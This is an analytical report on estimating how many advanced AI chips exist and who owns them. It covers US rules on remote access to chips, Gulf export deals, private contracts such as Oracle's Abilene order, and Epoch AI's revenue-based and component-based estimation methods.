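The new US rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

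This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H100s or about 300 Blackwell GPUs.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. An operator that starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Data centers run by American companies are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

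The export rule covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by renting to a middleman.

The rule does create new records, most fully described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026):

| Record | Who makes it | What it can show |
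|---|---|---|
| License applications | Exporters and data-center operators | Large rentals to Chinese companies, existing or planned |
| Customer checks | Data centers and their suppliers | Who owns or controls each customer |
| Filings for recommender systems | Companies that claim the exemption | Compute used only to rank or suggest products and content |
| Monthly shipment reports | Suppliers to American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Product, quantity, performance, date, buyer and ultimate parent |

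The monthly reports are the closest to a chip register because they list chip models and quantities. But they cover only new shipments to American-headquartered companies in five countries, and they won't show who later rents the chips. License applications are more relevant to Chinese use. If every existing provider applied, officials could add up their capacity to get the first official estimate of large-scale offshore rental. American law normally keeps such applications confidential, so outsiders would see a total only if the government chose to publish one.

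Many providers may not apply. The Bureau holds that exporters already needed a license if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data center's compute, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. An application could expose a past violation, so an operator might prefer to drop its Chinese customers or stay silent. Lawyers also dispute the Bureau's position. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims about earlier deployments contestable, and WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has legal authority for all of the rule, since Congress never passed a bill that would have clearly granted it.

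Smaller rentals will leave no license record. The threshold applies to one data center, or to several that share resources and workloads as a single system. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, 14,000 in all, without any site needing a license. It couldn't link the sites for one large training run, but it could use them to serve models to customers. The rule is also written for data centers overseas, so rentals inside the United States would probably go unrecorded.

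Malaysia may provide a second source. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare those imports with American shipment reports, but they would still need the operators' customer records to learn who was using the chips.

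## Accounting for bilateral deals

Some of the largest chip purchases begin as deals between two parties that publish only part of the terms. One kind is an agreement between the United States and another government to allow exports of AI chips, often in return for investment and security promises. The other is a private contract between a chip maker or cloud company and a single customer. Both kinds tend to be announced with a large figure, which is often a maximum or a plan for several years ahead.

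| | Agreement between governments | Private contract |
|---|---|---|
| Usually public | Approved companies, maximum number of chips, planned power | Total value or power, sometimes the site and number of chips |
| Usually not public | Security conditions, delivery dates, number shipped | Price per chip, exact models, delivery dates, cancellation rights, sometimes the customer |

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, is typical. In it, the department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urged the department to publish these requirements and set a timetable for deliveries.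 Outsiders don't know how many chips have arrived, though American officials should if the companies report as required.

### Following a deal to the data center

The safest way to follow a deal is to keep a separate number for each stage:

| Stage | Useful evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Statements by the parties | Whether anyone has agreed to pay |
| Signed contract | Company filings, signed financing | Whether the buyer will take everything |
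| Export license | Government notices | Whether the buyer will use all of it |
| Shipment | Customs records, confirmation by buyer or seller | Whether anyone has installed the chips |
| Operation | Power use, services on sale | Who uses the chips |

A number for a later stage should never be added to one for an earlier stage, because both describe the same chips. If nobody has published a number for a stage, its entry should stay blank. Nvidia's guarantees for its customers don't belong in the table.

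Some deals skip the licensing stage. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces its license requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups of countries, and for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. For other deals, the first firm evidence after the contract may be the shipment itself.

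### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the UAE announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the campus will include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the state-backed G42 is developing with American partners. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for G42, which by that estimate would have filled only about 7% of Stargate UAE.

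The first chips arrived about six months after the approval. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first batch on May 8, 2026, and said more were on the way, but he gave no number (The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026)). He expected the campus's first 200 megawatts "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026)). By June, the campus was expected to open before the end of the year (TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). At Soliman's ratio, 200 megawatts would take 100,000 chips, almost three times as many as G42's license allows. Neither the license nor the power figure is a reasonable substitute for the missing delivery figure.

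Microsoft has disclosed more about its own chips in the UAE. By late 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and licenses to send the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in the form of GB300s. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* reports the second figure as 60,400 GB300s, which greatly overstates it. An A100's peak 8-bit rating is just under a third of an H100's, and a GB300's is about 2.5 times an H100's. The licenses therefore covered roughly 7,600 GB300s, or 19,000 H100e. The chips already in the country came to about 6,800 H100e.

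Since July 2026, the main buyers in the UAE have had no published limit. The Federal Register rule allows license-free purchases by UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need licenses. The Bureau expects the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, so outsiders will have even fewer official quantities to look for. It expects no change in exporters' electronic filings, but those are confidential.

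G42's and Core42's access ends on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or get a new approval. American export-control experts don't know what becoming a US company would involve, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). If G42 did become one, a table that groups chips by the owner's nationality might move its whole fleet from the UAE to the United States, although every chip would still be in Abu Dhabi.

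War is another reason to count chip deliveries separately from operating capacity. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that strikes in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-center zones in the UAE. It isn't clear whether any AI chips were lost.

### Saudi Arabia

Humain has announced several totals that overlap. In May 2025 Nvidia described a plan for several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. In November Humain raised the plan to as many as 600,000 over three years. The new plan also covered sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, though people often treat the 600,000 as a Saudi figure. On the same day as Humain's November announcement, the Commerce Department licensed less than 6% of that number.

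Two other announcements make the total harder to work out. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud division was to install up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh and that xAI was to join Humain in launching about 18,000 GB300s. The GB300s were the same chips as in the May plan, but it is unclear whether the 150,000 GPUs were part of the 600,000.

More recent plans are smaller and more specific. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of computing, or about 27,000 GPUs. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the first 6,000, all B300s, were due in the last quarter of 2026, with 21,000 Rubin GPUs to follow from mid-2027. The plan includes 50 megawatts for a US customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

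Humain's known license may be too small even for this. If a B300 counts as one GB300, the 6,000 B300s would leave room for about 29,000 GB300s. The other 21,000 chips, which are Rubin GPUs, would exceed the limit if officials count each as more than 1.4 GB300s. The cluster with xAI would leave even less room. The license is also less secure than the UAE's status, because the United States can revoke it for a specific product or user.

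Signed financing is better evidence than a plan because a lender has committed money. In November Humain secured a loan facility for about 25 megawatts of GPUs, under a program that began with a non-binding framework for up to 250 megawatts (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*). If each chip uses as much power as in the October plan, 25 megawatts would run about 10,700 B300s or 7,500 Rubin GPUs.

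Some capacity is already in use. Humain was serving customers with Nvidia B300s and AMD's MI355X chips by September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*, which gives no number for either. As of early December, the two countries' records look like this:

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Up to 600,000 GPUs, some of them in the United States |
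| Signed contract | Quantities not public | Financing for about 25 megawatts of GPUs |
| Export license | 35,000 GB300s' worth for G42 in 2025; no limit for approved buyers since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s' worth for Humain |
| Shipment | A first batch, of unknown size | Some chips, number unknown |
| Operation | First 200 megawatts of the campus due by the end of 2026 | Some B300s and MI355Xs, numbers unknown |

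The most recent licensed quantities for G42 and Humain are a year old, and no public delivery figure is available to compare them with.

Newer deals in the region are much larger. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds approved exports to planned use. The US government has approved exports of 300,000 chips to Qatar, while Nvidia's partners plan to use 200,000 in Israel by 2030. Up to 200,000 of the chips for Qatar will go to American-owned data centers, so a count of Qatari-owned chips would leave out most of the 300,000.

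### Oracle's $40 billion for Abilene

Private contracts raise the same problem, but there is no license to check them against. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. That would be $100,000 per chip. But Epoch AI found that GB200 servers, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, which would make the total about $20 billion.

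Epoch suggests that the $40 billion might cover an expansion beyond 400,000 GPUs, or include things other than computing equipment. The reporter or a source may also have confused two units, because Nvidia uses "GB200" for a pair of GPUs. Epoch's figures for power (2,080 watts of IT power per GPU) and cost ($38 billion per gigawatt for a whole data center) make it possible to test each explanation:

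| What the $40 billion might cover | Result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for 400,000 GPUs | $100,000 per GPU | At least twice the usual price |
| A whole data center for 400,000 GPUs | About $32 billion | $8 billion left over |
| Servers for an expanded site | 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each | Needs about 1.7 GW of IT power |
| Servers with 400,000 pairs of GPUs | 800,000 GPUs at $50,000 each | Needs about 1.7 GW of IT power |
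| A whole data center for an expanded site | About 500,000 GPUs | Doesn't match the reported number of chips |

The last explanation seems the most likely, because it assumes only a modest expansion and an ordinary price. If so, the reported chip count covers one phase of the project, and the dollar figure covers something larger. Oracle hadn't spent $40 billion on Nvidia equipment for Abilene by April 2026, since its entire capital spending in the year to November 2025 was about $35 billion.

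The number of chips installed was also well below 400,000. Epoch estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026. At 2.5 H100e per GPU, the March figure is about 204,000 GPUs, or about half the reported order. Epoch also put the site's IT power at 590 megawatts in March. That is enough for about 284,000 GPUs at 2,080 watts each, so some of the capacity may still have been empty. The 400,000-GPU phase was still unfinished in April.

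Recording the whole order as 2025 supply would have added a million H100e, four times what was running at the site that September. Adding the order to Epoch's estimate of Oracle's purchases would also be a mistake, because that estimate already includes the chips in Abilene.

### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" revenue

Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI", or about $29 billion if the share applies to fiscal 2026. Epoch calls this a marketing term without a clear definition. In practice it refers to computing projects meant to make a country other than the United States more capable or independent in AI. Governments promote these projects, but the owners are usually companies, many of them neoclouds.

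A reader therefore can't add sovereign AI purchases to neocloud purchases. Suppose neoclouds account for 20% of a supplier's revenue and sovereign AI for 15%. Their combined share could be anywhere from 20% to 35%, depending on how much of the sovereign revenue comes from neoclouds. Epoch thinks the overlap with American hyperscalers is small but can't rule it out.

The category doesn't measure Gulf purchases either. Nvidia said its revenue in the category came mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but the chips may be in other countries, as with Nvidia's revenue by country. For example, Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts at a Saudi site.

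National announcements can also be about buildings. In September 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced up to 2 GW of AI infrastructure in Australia by 2027 with eight local companies, including the neoclouds Firmus, Sharon AI and IREN. The plan is for land, power and building shells that could hold several generations of Nvidia equipment, not an order for chips. The companies may also announce the same sites separately.

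### A review of 775 projects

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of such projects. It examines how often a foreign government might have legal authority over a data center because of its operator's nationality. In 2024 the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, first with the AI search tool Perplexity and then, where it found nothing clear, with Google and industry databases. After checking all the data by hand, they had 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

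Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used the value of the investment as a rough measure of computing capacity:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

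Projects known to be run by American companies were fairly few but made up 48% of the total value. The true share could be as high as 84% if American companies also ran every project with no identified operator. Among projects with a known operator, the American share by value was 75%.

Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the American government might have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. This conclusion is weaker than their other findings because they treat dollars of planned and existing investment as running capacity. They also point out that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control.

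The $360 billion is no better as a measure of supply. It includes planned projects that had not been built, and 12% of all projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. Many entries had no known value, and some covered several sites. China's projects are probably underrepresented. The researchers also asked Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored government-backed projects. Their search ended before the Gulf agreements of 2025, but the dataset is a useful list of older projects to follow up.

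### One project, three announcements

Suppose a company is building a national AI center with 50,000 GPUs. The government announces a 115-megawatt center, the developer a $2.5 billion investment and the chip supplier an order for 50,000 GPUs. All three figures describe the same chips, but because the units differ, an analyst may take them for three projects and convert each into 50,000 GPUs. Meanwhile, another company buys 30,000 GPUs and announces nothing. Once the supplier has delivered all the chips, the records show:

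| | Chips delivered | Chips in announcements | Chips in supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI center | 50,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Unannounced purchase | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 |

The total from announcements is almost twice the real one, yet it leaves out the second buyer. The supplier's revenue covers both purchases but doesn't show where the chips went.

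Real projects are harder to match because each company may announce a different part. Humain and DataVolt are developing the Saudi campus where Nebius plans to rent capacity, and DataVolt will own and operate it. The first phase is designed for 360 megawatts, of which 100 are under construction, and Nebius may take 50 of those. Adding the three figures would give 510 megawatts for a 360-megawatt phase.

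It helps to file announcements by site and phase, with the owner, operator, tenant and chip supplier in one entry. An analyst can then subtract the deliveries the parties have confirmed from an estimate of the supplier's total sales. In the invented example, this leaves the 30,000 unannounced chips. With real figures, the remainder would also include ordinary small orders and any error in the sales estimate, so it could suggest how much buying went unannounced but couldn't identify a particular deal.

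## Estimating supply from sales and components

Few suppliers publish how many AI chips they sell, so estimates of their total sales usually start from revenue. The main public attempt is *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a database that Epoch AI keeps up to date. Its method varies by supplier because each discloses different information.

### Nvidia's revenue, divided by price

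Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue and removes the 1–5% that it attributes to software and cloud services. It divides the rest among chip models, relying mostly on Nvidia's comments to investors. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Each model's revenue is then divided by an estimated price:

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ price per chip

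Suppose Nvidia earns $40 billion from compute in a quarter, 98% of it from hardware and 70% of that from GB200s. The GB200 revenue is then $27.4 billion, which means 832,000 GPUs at $33,000 each or 653,000 at $42,000. Those two prices are the ends of Epoch's range for the GB200:

| Chip | Period | Price range per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2022–2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
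| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 (for China) | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 (for China) | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| GB200 | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The relevant price is what Nvidia's compute business earns per chip, which can be less than the buyer pays. Analysts put a GB200 rack at $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but some of that pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and some may go to a server maker. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range by an amount it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

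To account for uncertainty in the inputs, a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the published estimate, and the middle 90% of them form the 90% interval, whose reliability depends on the input ranges. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that 521,000 B200s were sold in the first quarter of 2025, with an interval of 444,000 to 609,000.

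### $100 billion or $126 billion of Hoppers

In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion through October, not counting China. That is $25,000 each. But the revenue that Epoch AI attributes to the same chips comes to about $126 billion, and the number of chips this represents depends on the price:

| Hopper revenue | Average price | Chips |
|---|---|---|
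| $100 billion | $25,000 | 4.0 million |
| $126 billion | $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| $126 billion | $25,000 | 5.0 million |

Huang's figures look rounded. If he rounded to the nearest million, the real number of Hoppers was below 4.5 million, and $126 billion of revenue would mean an average price of at least $28,000. So either Hoppers cost more than $25,000 on average or some of the $126 billion came from something else.

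Part of the $26 billion gap could be server equipment that Nvidia sold with the chips, or more software than Epoch assumes. Epoch may also have counted some A100 or Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. The L40, a cheaper data-center card that Epoch doesn't track, could also account for some of the gap, but one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, far too little to explain all of it. Epoch chose prices nearer $30,000 for most years, which makes rounding the main explanation.

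### The model against Nvidia's totals

Huang counted each die as a GPU, according to the small print on his slide. Each Blackwell chip has two dies, so his figure of 6 million GPUs means 3 million chips. Counted his way, a rack usually described as having 72 GPUs has 144. Anyone who missed the small print and multiplied 6 million by 2.5 H100e per chip would get 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million.

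With that corrected, the two sets of totals through October 2025 are fairly close:

| Outside China | Nvidia | Epoch's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's disclosed figure is weaker evidence for Epoch's model than an independent test would be, because Epoch adjusted the model to fit that figure. In January 2026 Epoch fixed a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back to almost what it had been before the fix.

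Blackwell is a fairer test, and the model does worse on it. Even the upper ends of its 90% intervals for each quarter add up to only 2.97 million Blackwells, slightly below Nvidia's figure of 3 million. Rounding probably doesn't explain the gap. If the true total were 2.54 million chips, they would contain about 5 million dies, and the head of a listed company is unlikely to round that up to 6 million.

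The model's Blackwell prices may be too high. Dividing its Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion by 3 million chips gives $33,000 each, at the bottom of the GB200 price range. That average could be right if Nvidia sold many cheaper versions outside GB200 and GB300 systems. Epoch may also have attributed too much revenue to Hopper. Moving the $9 billion for the 300,000 surplus Hoppers to Blackwell would add about 230,000 Blackwell chips, or half of the missing chips.

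### Google: what Broadcom charges

Until recently, Google had no TPU sales to report because it used the chips itself. Epoch AI therefore estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which has the chips made. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, and its executives have said that custom chips make up 65–70% of its AI chip revenue, which implies $8–8.5 billion for that year. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. The same approach gives about $12 billion for 2025.

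Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch estimates Broadcom's margin at 50% to 65%. If a TPUv7 costs $5,000 to make, Google pays Broadcom $10,000 at the low end of that range and $14,300 at the high end. Epoch's median price estimate is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

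The mix of models matters even more. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the small v5e chips or 244,000 of the newer v6e, but the v6e chips have three times the total capacity. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch concluded that Google had switched to newer models sooner than Epoch had thought. Epoch's count of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their capacity rose by 36%.

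Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to divide by chip type. The company had six custom-chip customers by the May-July 2026 quarter, when it shipped TPUs to Google and Anthropic and began delivering OpenAI's first chip, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕*. Custom chips brought in $12.2 billion, or 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI revenue. At $12,000 per TPU, attributing 10% more or less of that $12.2 billion to TPUs would change the estimated number of TPUs by about 100,000.

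In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch's Josh You estimates shipments of about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If this is Broadcom's fiscal quarter, the average price was at most $15,250, even if all custom-chip revenue came from TPUs. That is compatible with Epoch's price range for the v7.

### Amazon: a count that replaced a guess

Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from two large data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi, which together held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025. Epoch guessed that these data centers had 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing the data centers' chip count by both shares gives a total of roughly 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch published a higher estimate of 2.5 million,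 and said in a note in its January data that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million.

In February 2026 Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch adopted that figure in March, cutting its totals by about 740,000 H100 equivalents. The two sites must have held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, so both of Epoch's shares were probably too low.

Even Amazon's own figure is imprecise, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the statement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that this might add an error of around 10%. It knows much less about Amazon's other chips. Its estimate for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia in 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million chips. Each is equivalent to about a fifth of an H100, so even a million would add only 190,000 H100e. As of February 2026, Epoch AI left out Trainium3.

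### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' figures. These broadly agree that Huawei made 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, apart from the Financial Times, which reported 200,000. For 2025 they disagree about how many were 910Bs and how many were the newer 910C, which is more than twice as powerful. The last column below applies Epoch's ratings to each estimate:

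| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein's total is 12% below Epoch's in chips but 26% below it in H100e, which puts it outside Epoch's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. That interval therefore mainly reflects Epoch's trust in SemiAnalysis's more detailed work. The 910C's rating is also uncertain. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the chip, so Epoch assumes that figure is twice the 16-bit one.

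Cambricon's supply is simpler to estimate because its annual report gives the total number of chips it sold in 2025, which was 117,436. Some were small chips for devices outside data centers. Epoch uses the revenue from these small chips to estimate that Cambricon sold about 7,200 of them, which leaves about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

The calculation behind the 7,200 assumes that everything Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590, although the production figure covers all products. This assumption has little effect, since the total would rise by less than 7% if Cambricon had sold no small chips at all. The chip's rating is a bigger problem, because published figures imply anything from 0.26 to about 0.35 H100e. Even at the higher rating, Cambricon's 2025 sales come to less than 40,000 H100e, a small fraction of Huawei's.

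### How far to trust each estimate

From most to least reliable, the estimates probably rank as follows:

| Estimate | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, two totals from its chief executive | Prices, and the split between chip models |
| Amazon's Trainium2, total to the end of 2025 | The company's own count | Timing, and the meaning of "landed" |
| Cambricon | The company's own count | The chip's rating |
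| Google's TPU | Broadcom's revenue | Google's share, the price and the mix of models |
| AMD | One disclosed total, over $5 billion of AI chip revenue in 2024 | AI chips' share of data-center revenue in other periods |
| Huawei | Outside analysts | No disclosed total to check them against |

Epoch AI also ranks Nvidia first, but it ranks Trainium last. Epoch mentions only indirect evidence in its explanation, so it probably wrote it before Amazon's disclosure. The ranking applies to totals over a year or more. Quarterly figures are weaker for every company, partly because Epoch spreads sales evenly when it converts fiscal quarters into calendar ones.

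### Wafers, packaging and memory

The supply of logic dies, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips anyone can make. Epoch AI uses this to check its sales figures for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Factories lose some chips along the way, so the sums have to allow for yield, the share of parts that work:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

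packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Suppose an estimate based on sales puts a designer's output at a million chips, each with two dies. If a logic wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the packages work, the designer would need about 50,000 logic wafers. At 15 packages per packaging wafer, it would also need about 70,000 packaging wafers. If the packaging plants could process only 60,000, they could have made at most 855,000 chips, and the sales estimate would be too high.

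Epoch also has to match components to the quarter in which they were used. It assumes that packaging and memory go into a chip eight weeks before its sale, so it counts two-thirds of them in the quarter before the sale. For logic wafers it assumes 10 weeks, which raises the share to about 77%.

It then adds chips that used components but brought in no revenue. Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States blocked their export in April 2025. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Those H200s alone equal 0.7 million H100e missing from sales totals.

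In 2025 the four designers' estimated use compared with supply like this:

| Component | Estimated supply | Share used | Most that output could have been above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion | About 90% | 11% |
| Advanced packaging | About 640,000 wafers | About 87% | 15% |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 3.8 million wafers | About 10% | Tenfold |

If the supply figures are right, there wasn't enough memory for the four companies to have made 50% more chips than Epoch estimates. This check can't rule out an undercount of 5 or 10%, and it is poor at finding overcounts. The supply of logic wafers hardly constrains the estimate, since phones and other products use most of them.

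Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the comparison as a check on its sales model. Epoch calculates the demand for components from its own sales estimates, so the check shows only whether those estimates are possible and doesn't provide a second count of chips.

Other analysts' figures give Epoch AI's estimates some support. Epoch estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For 2025, Epoch estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for all of Broadcom's chips. If the difference were entirely TPUs, Epoch would be missing about a sixth of them, but some of it is probably chips for Meta and others. Epoch also cites SemiWiki's figures for the designers' shares of packaging as confirmation of its own, but this is weaker support because SemiWiki is also a main source for Epoch's estimate of total packaging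 capacity.

Component data can still be better evidence than information about data centers. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 made in 2024 gives about 1.4 million, the figure Amazon disclosed a year later.

In the last quarter of 2024, HBM that none of the four designers seems to have used made up 36% of the market, or about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them 7 million stacks that month, worth $1.3–1.7 billion at Epoch's prices. The unaccounted-for share of HBM fell to 15% in the next quarter.

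### From totals to owners

Once it has a total for each chip, Epoch AI divides it among owners. It credits TPUs to Google, Trainium to Amazon and Huawei's chips to China as a whole. It counts China's legal Nvidia chips from sales of the models made for that market. The hyperscalers' Nvidia chips take more work:

company's chips = Nvidia chips sold outside China × company's share of data-center revenue, adjusted for any discount

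If Nvidia sells a million chips outside China and Microsoft accounts for 21% of revenue, Microsoft gets 210,000 of them, or 221,000 if it pays 5% less than average.

Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates of each buyer's share and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers. It also keeps purchases by Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital spending, with some extra for Oracle. For 2025, this gives Microsoft 21%, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. The total would fit just as well if Amazon's share were 7% and Google's 11%, so the combined figure for the hyperscalers is more reliable than the figure for any one of them. On this basis, Epoch finds that the five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts whatever it can't assign in a category called "Other".

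Crediting every TPU to Google is no longer accurate, because Anthropic now buys them too. Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* reports that Anthropic is expected to be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027. An ownership table that still counted every TPU as Google's would then overstate Google's holdings by a large number of chips.

### Chips outside the totals

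Some omissions make the totals too low. Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI. It also leaves out all of the smaller designers, including Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, as well as Meta and Microsoft, which design chips for their own use. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Epoch thinks the missing designers together have less than 10% of the world's AI compute, which would be at most about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. It bases this on fairly shallow research and on the reasonable argument that a much bigger company would have attracted attention.

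The gap may be larger in China. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 included 758,000 chips from sellers other than Nvidia and Huawei. Even if Cambricon had met its full-year target of 500,000 in those six months, about 258,000 chips would have come from other sellers, most of them probably designers that Epoch doesn't track.

Leaving out the L40 has the opposite effect. Its revenue stays in the total for Hopper, so $2–3 billion of L40 sales would appear as about 65,000 to 100,000 H100s that Nvidia never made. The totals also include chips that their owners have retired, but this makes little difference so far. Removing every A100 and A800 sold since 2022 would lower the totals by only about 0.3 million H100e.

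### Estimates that depend on one another

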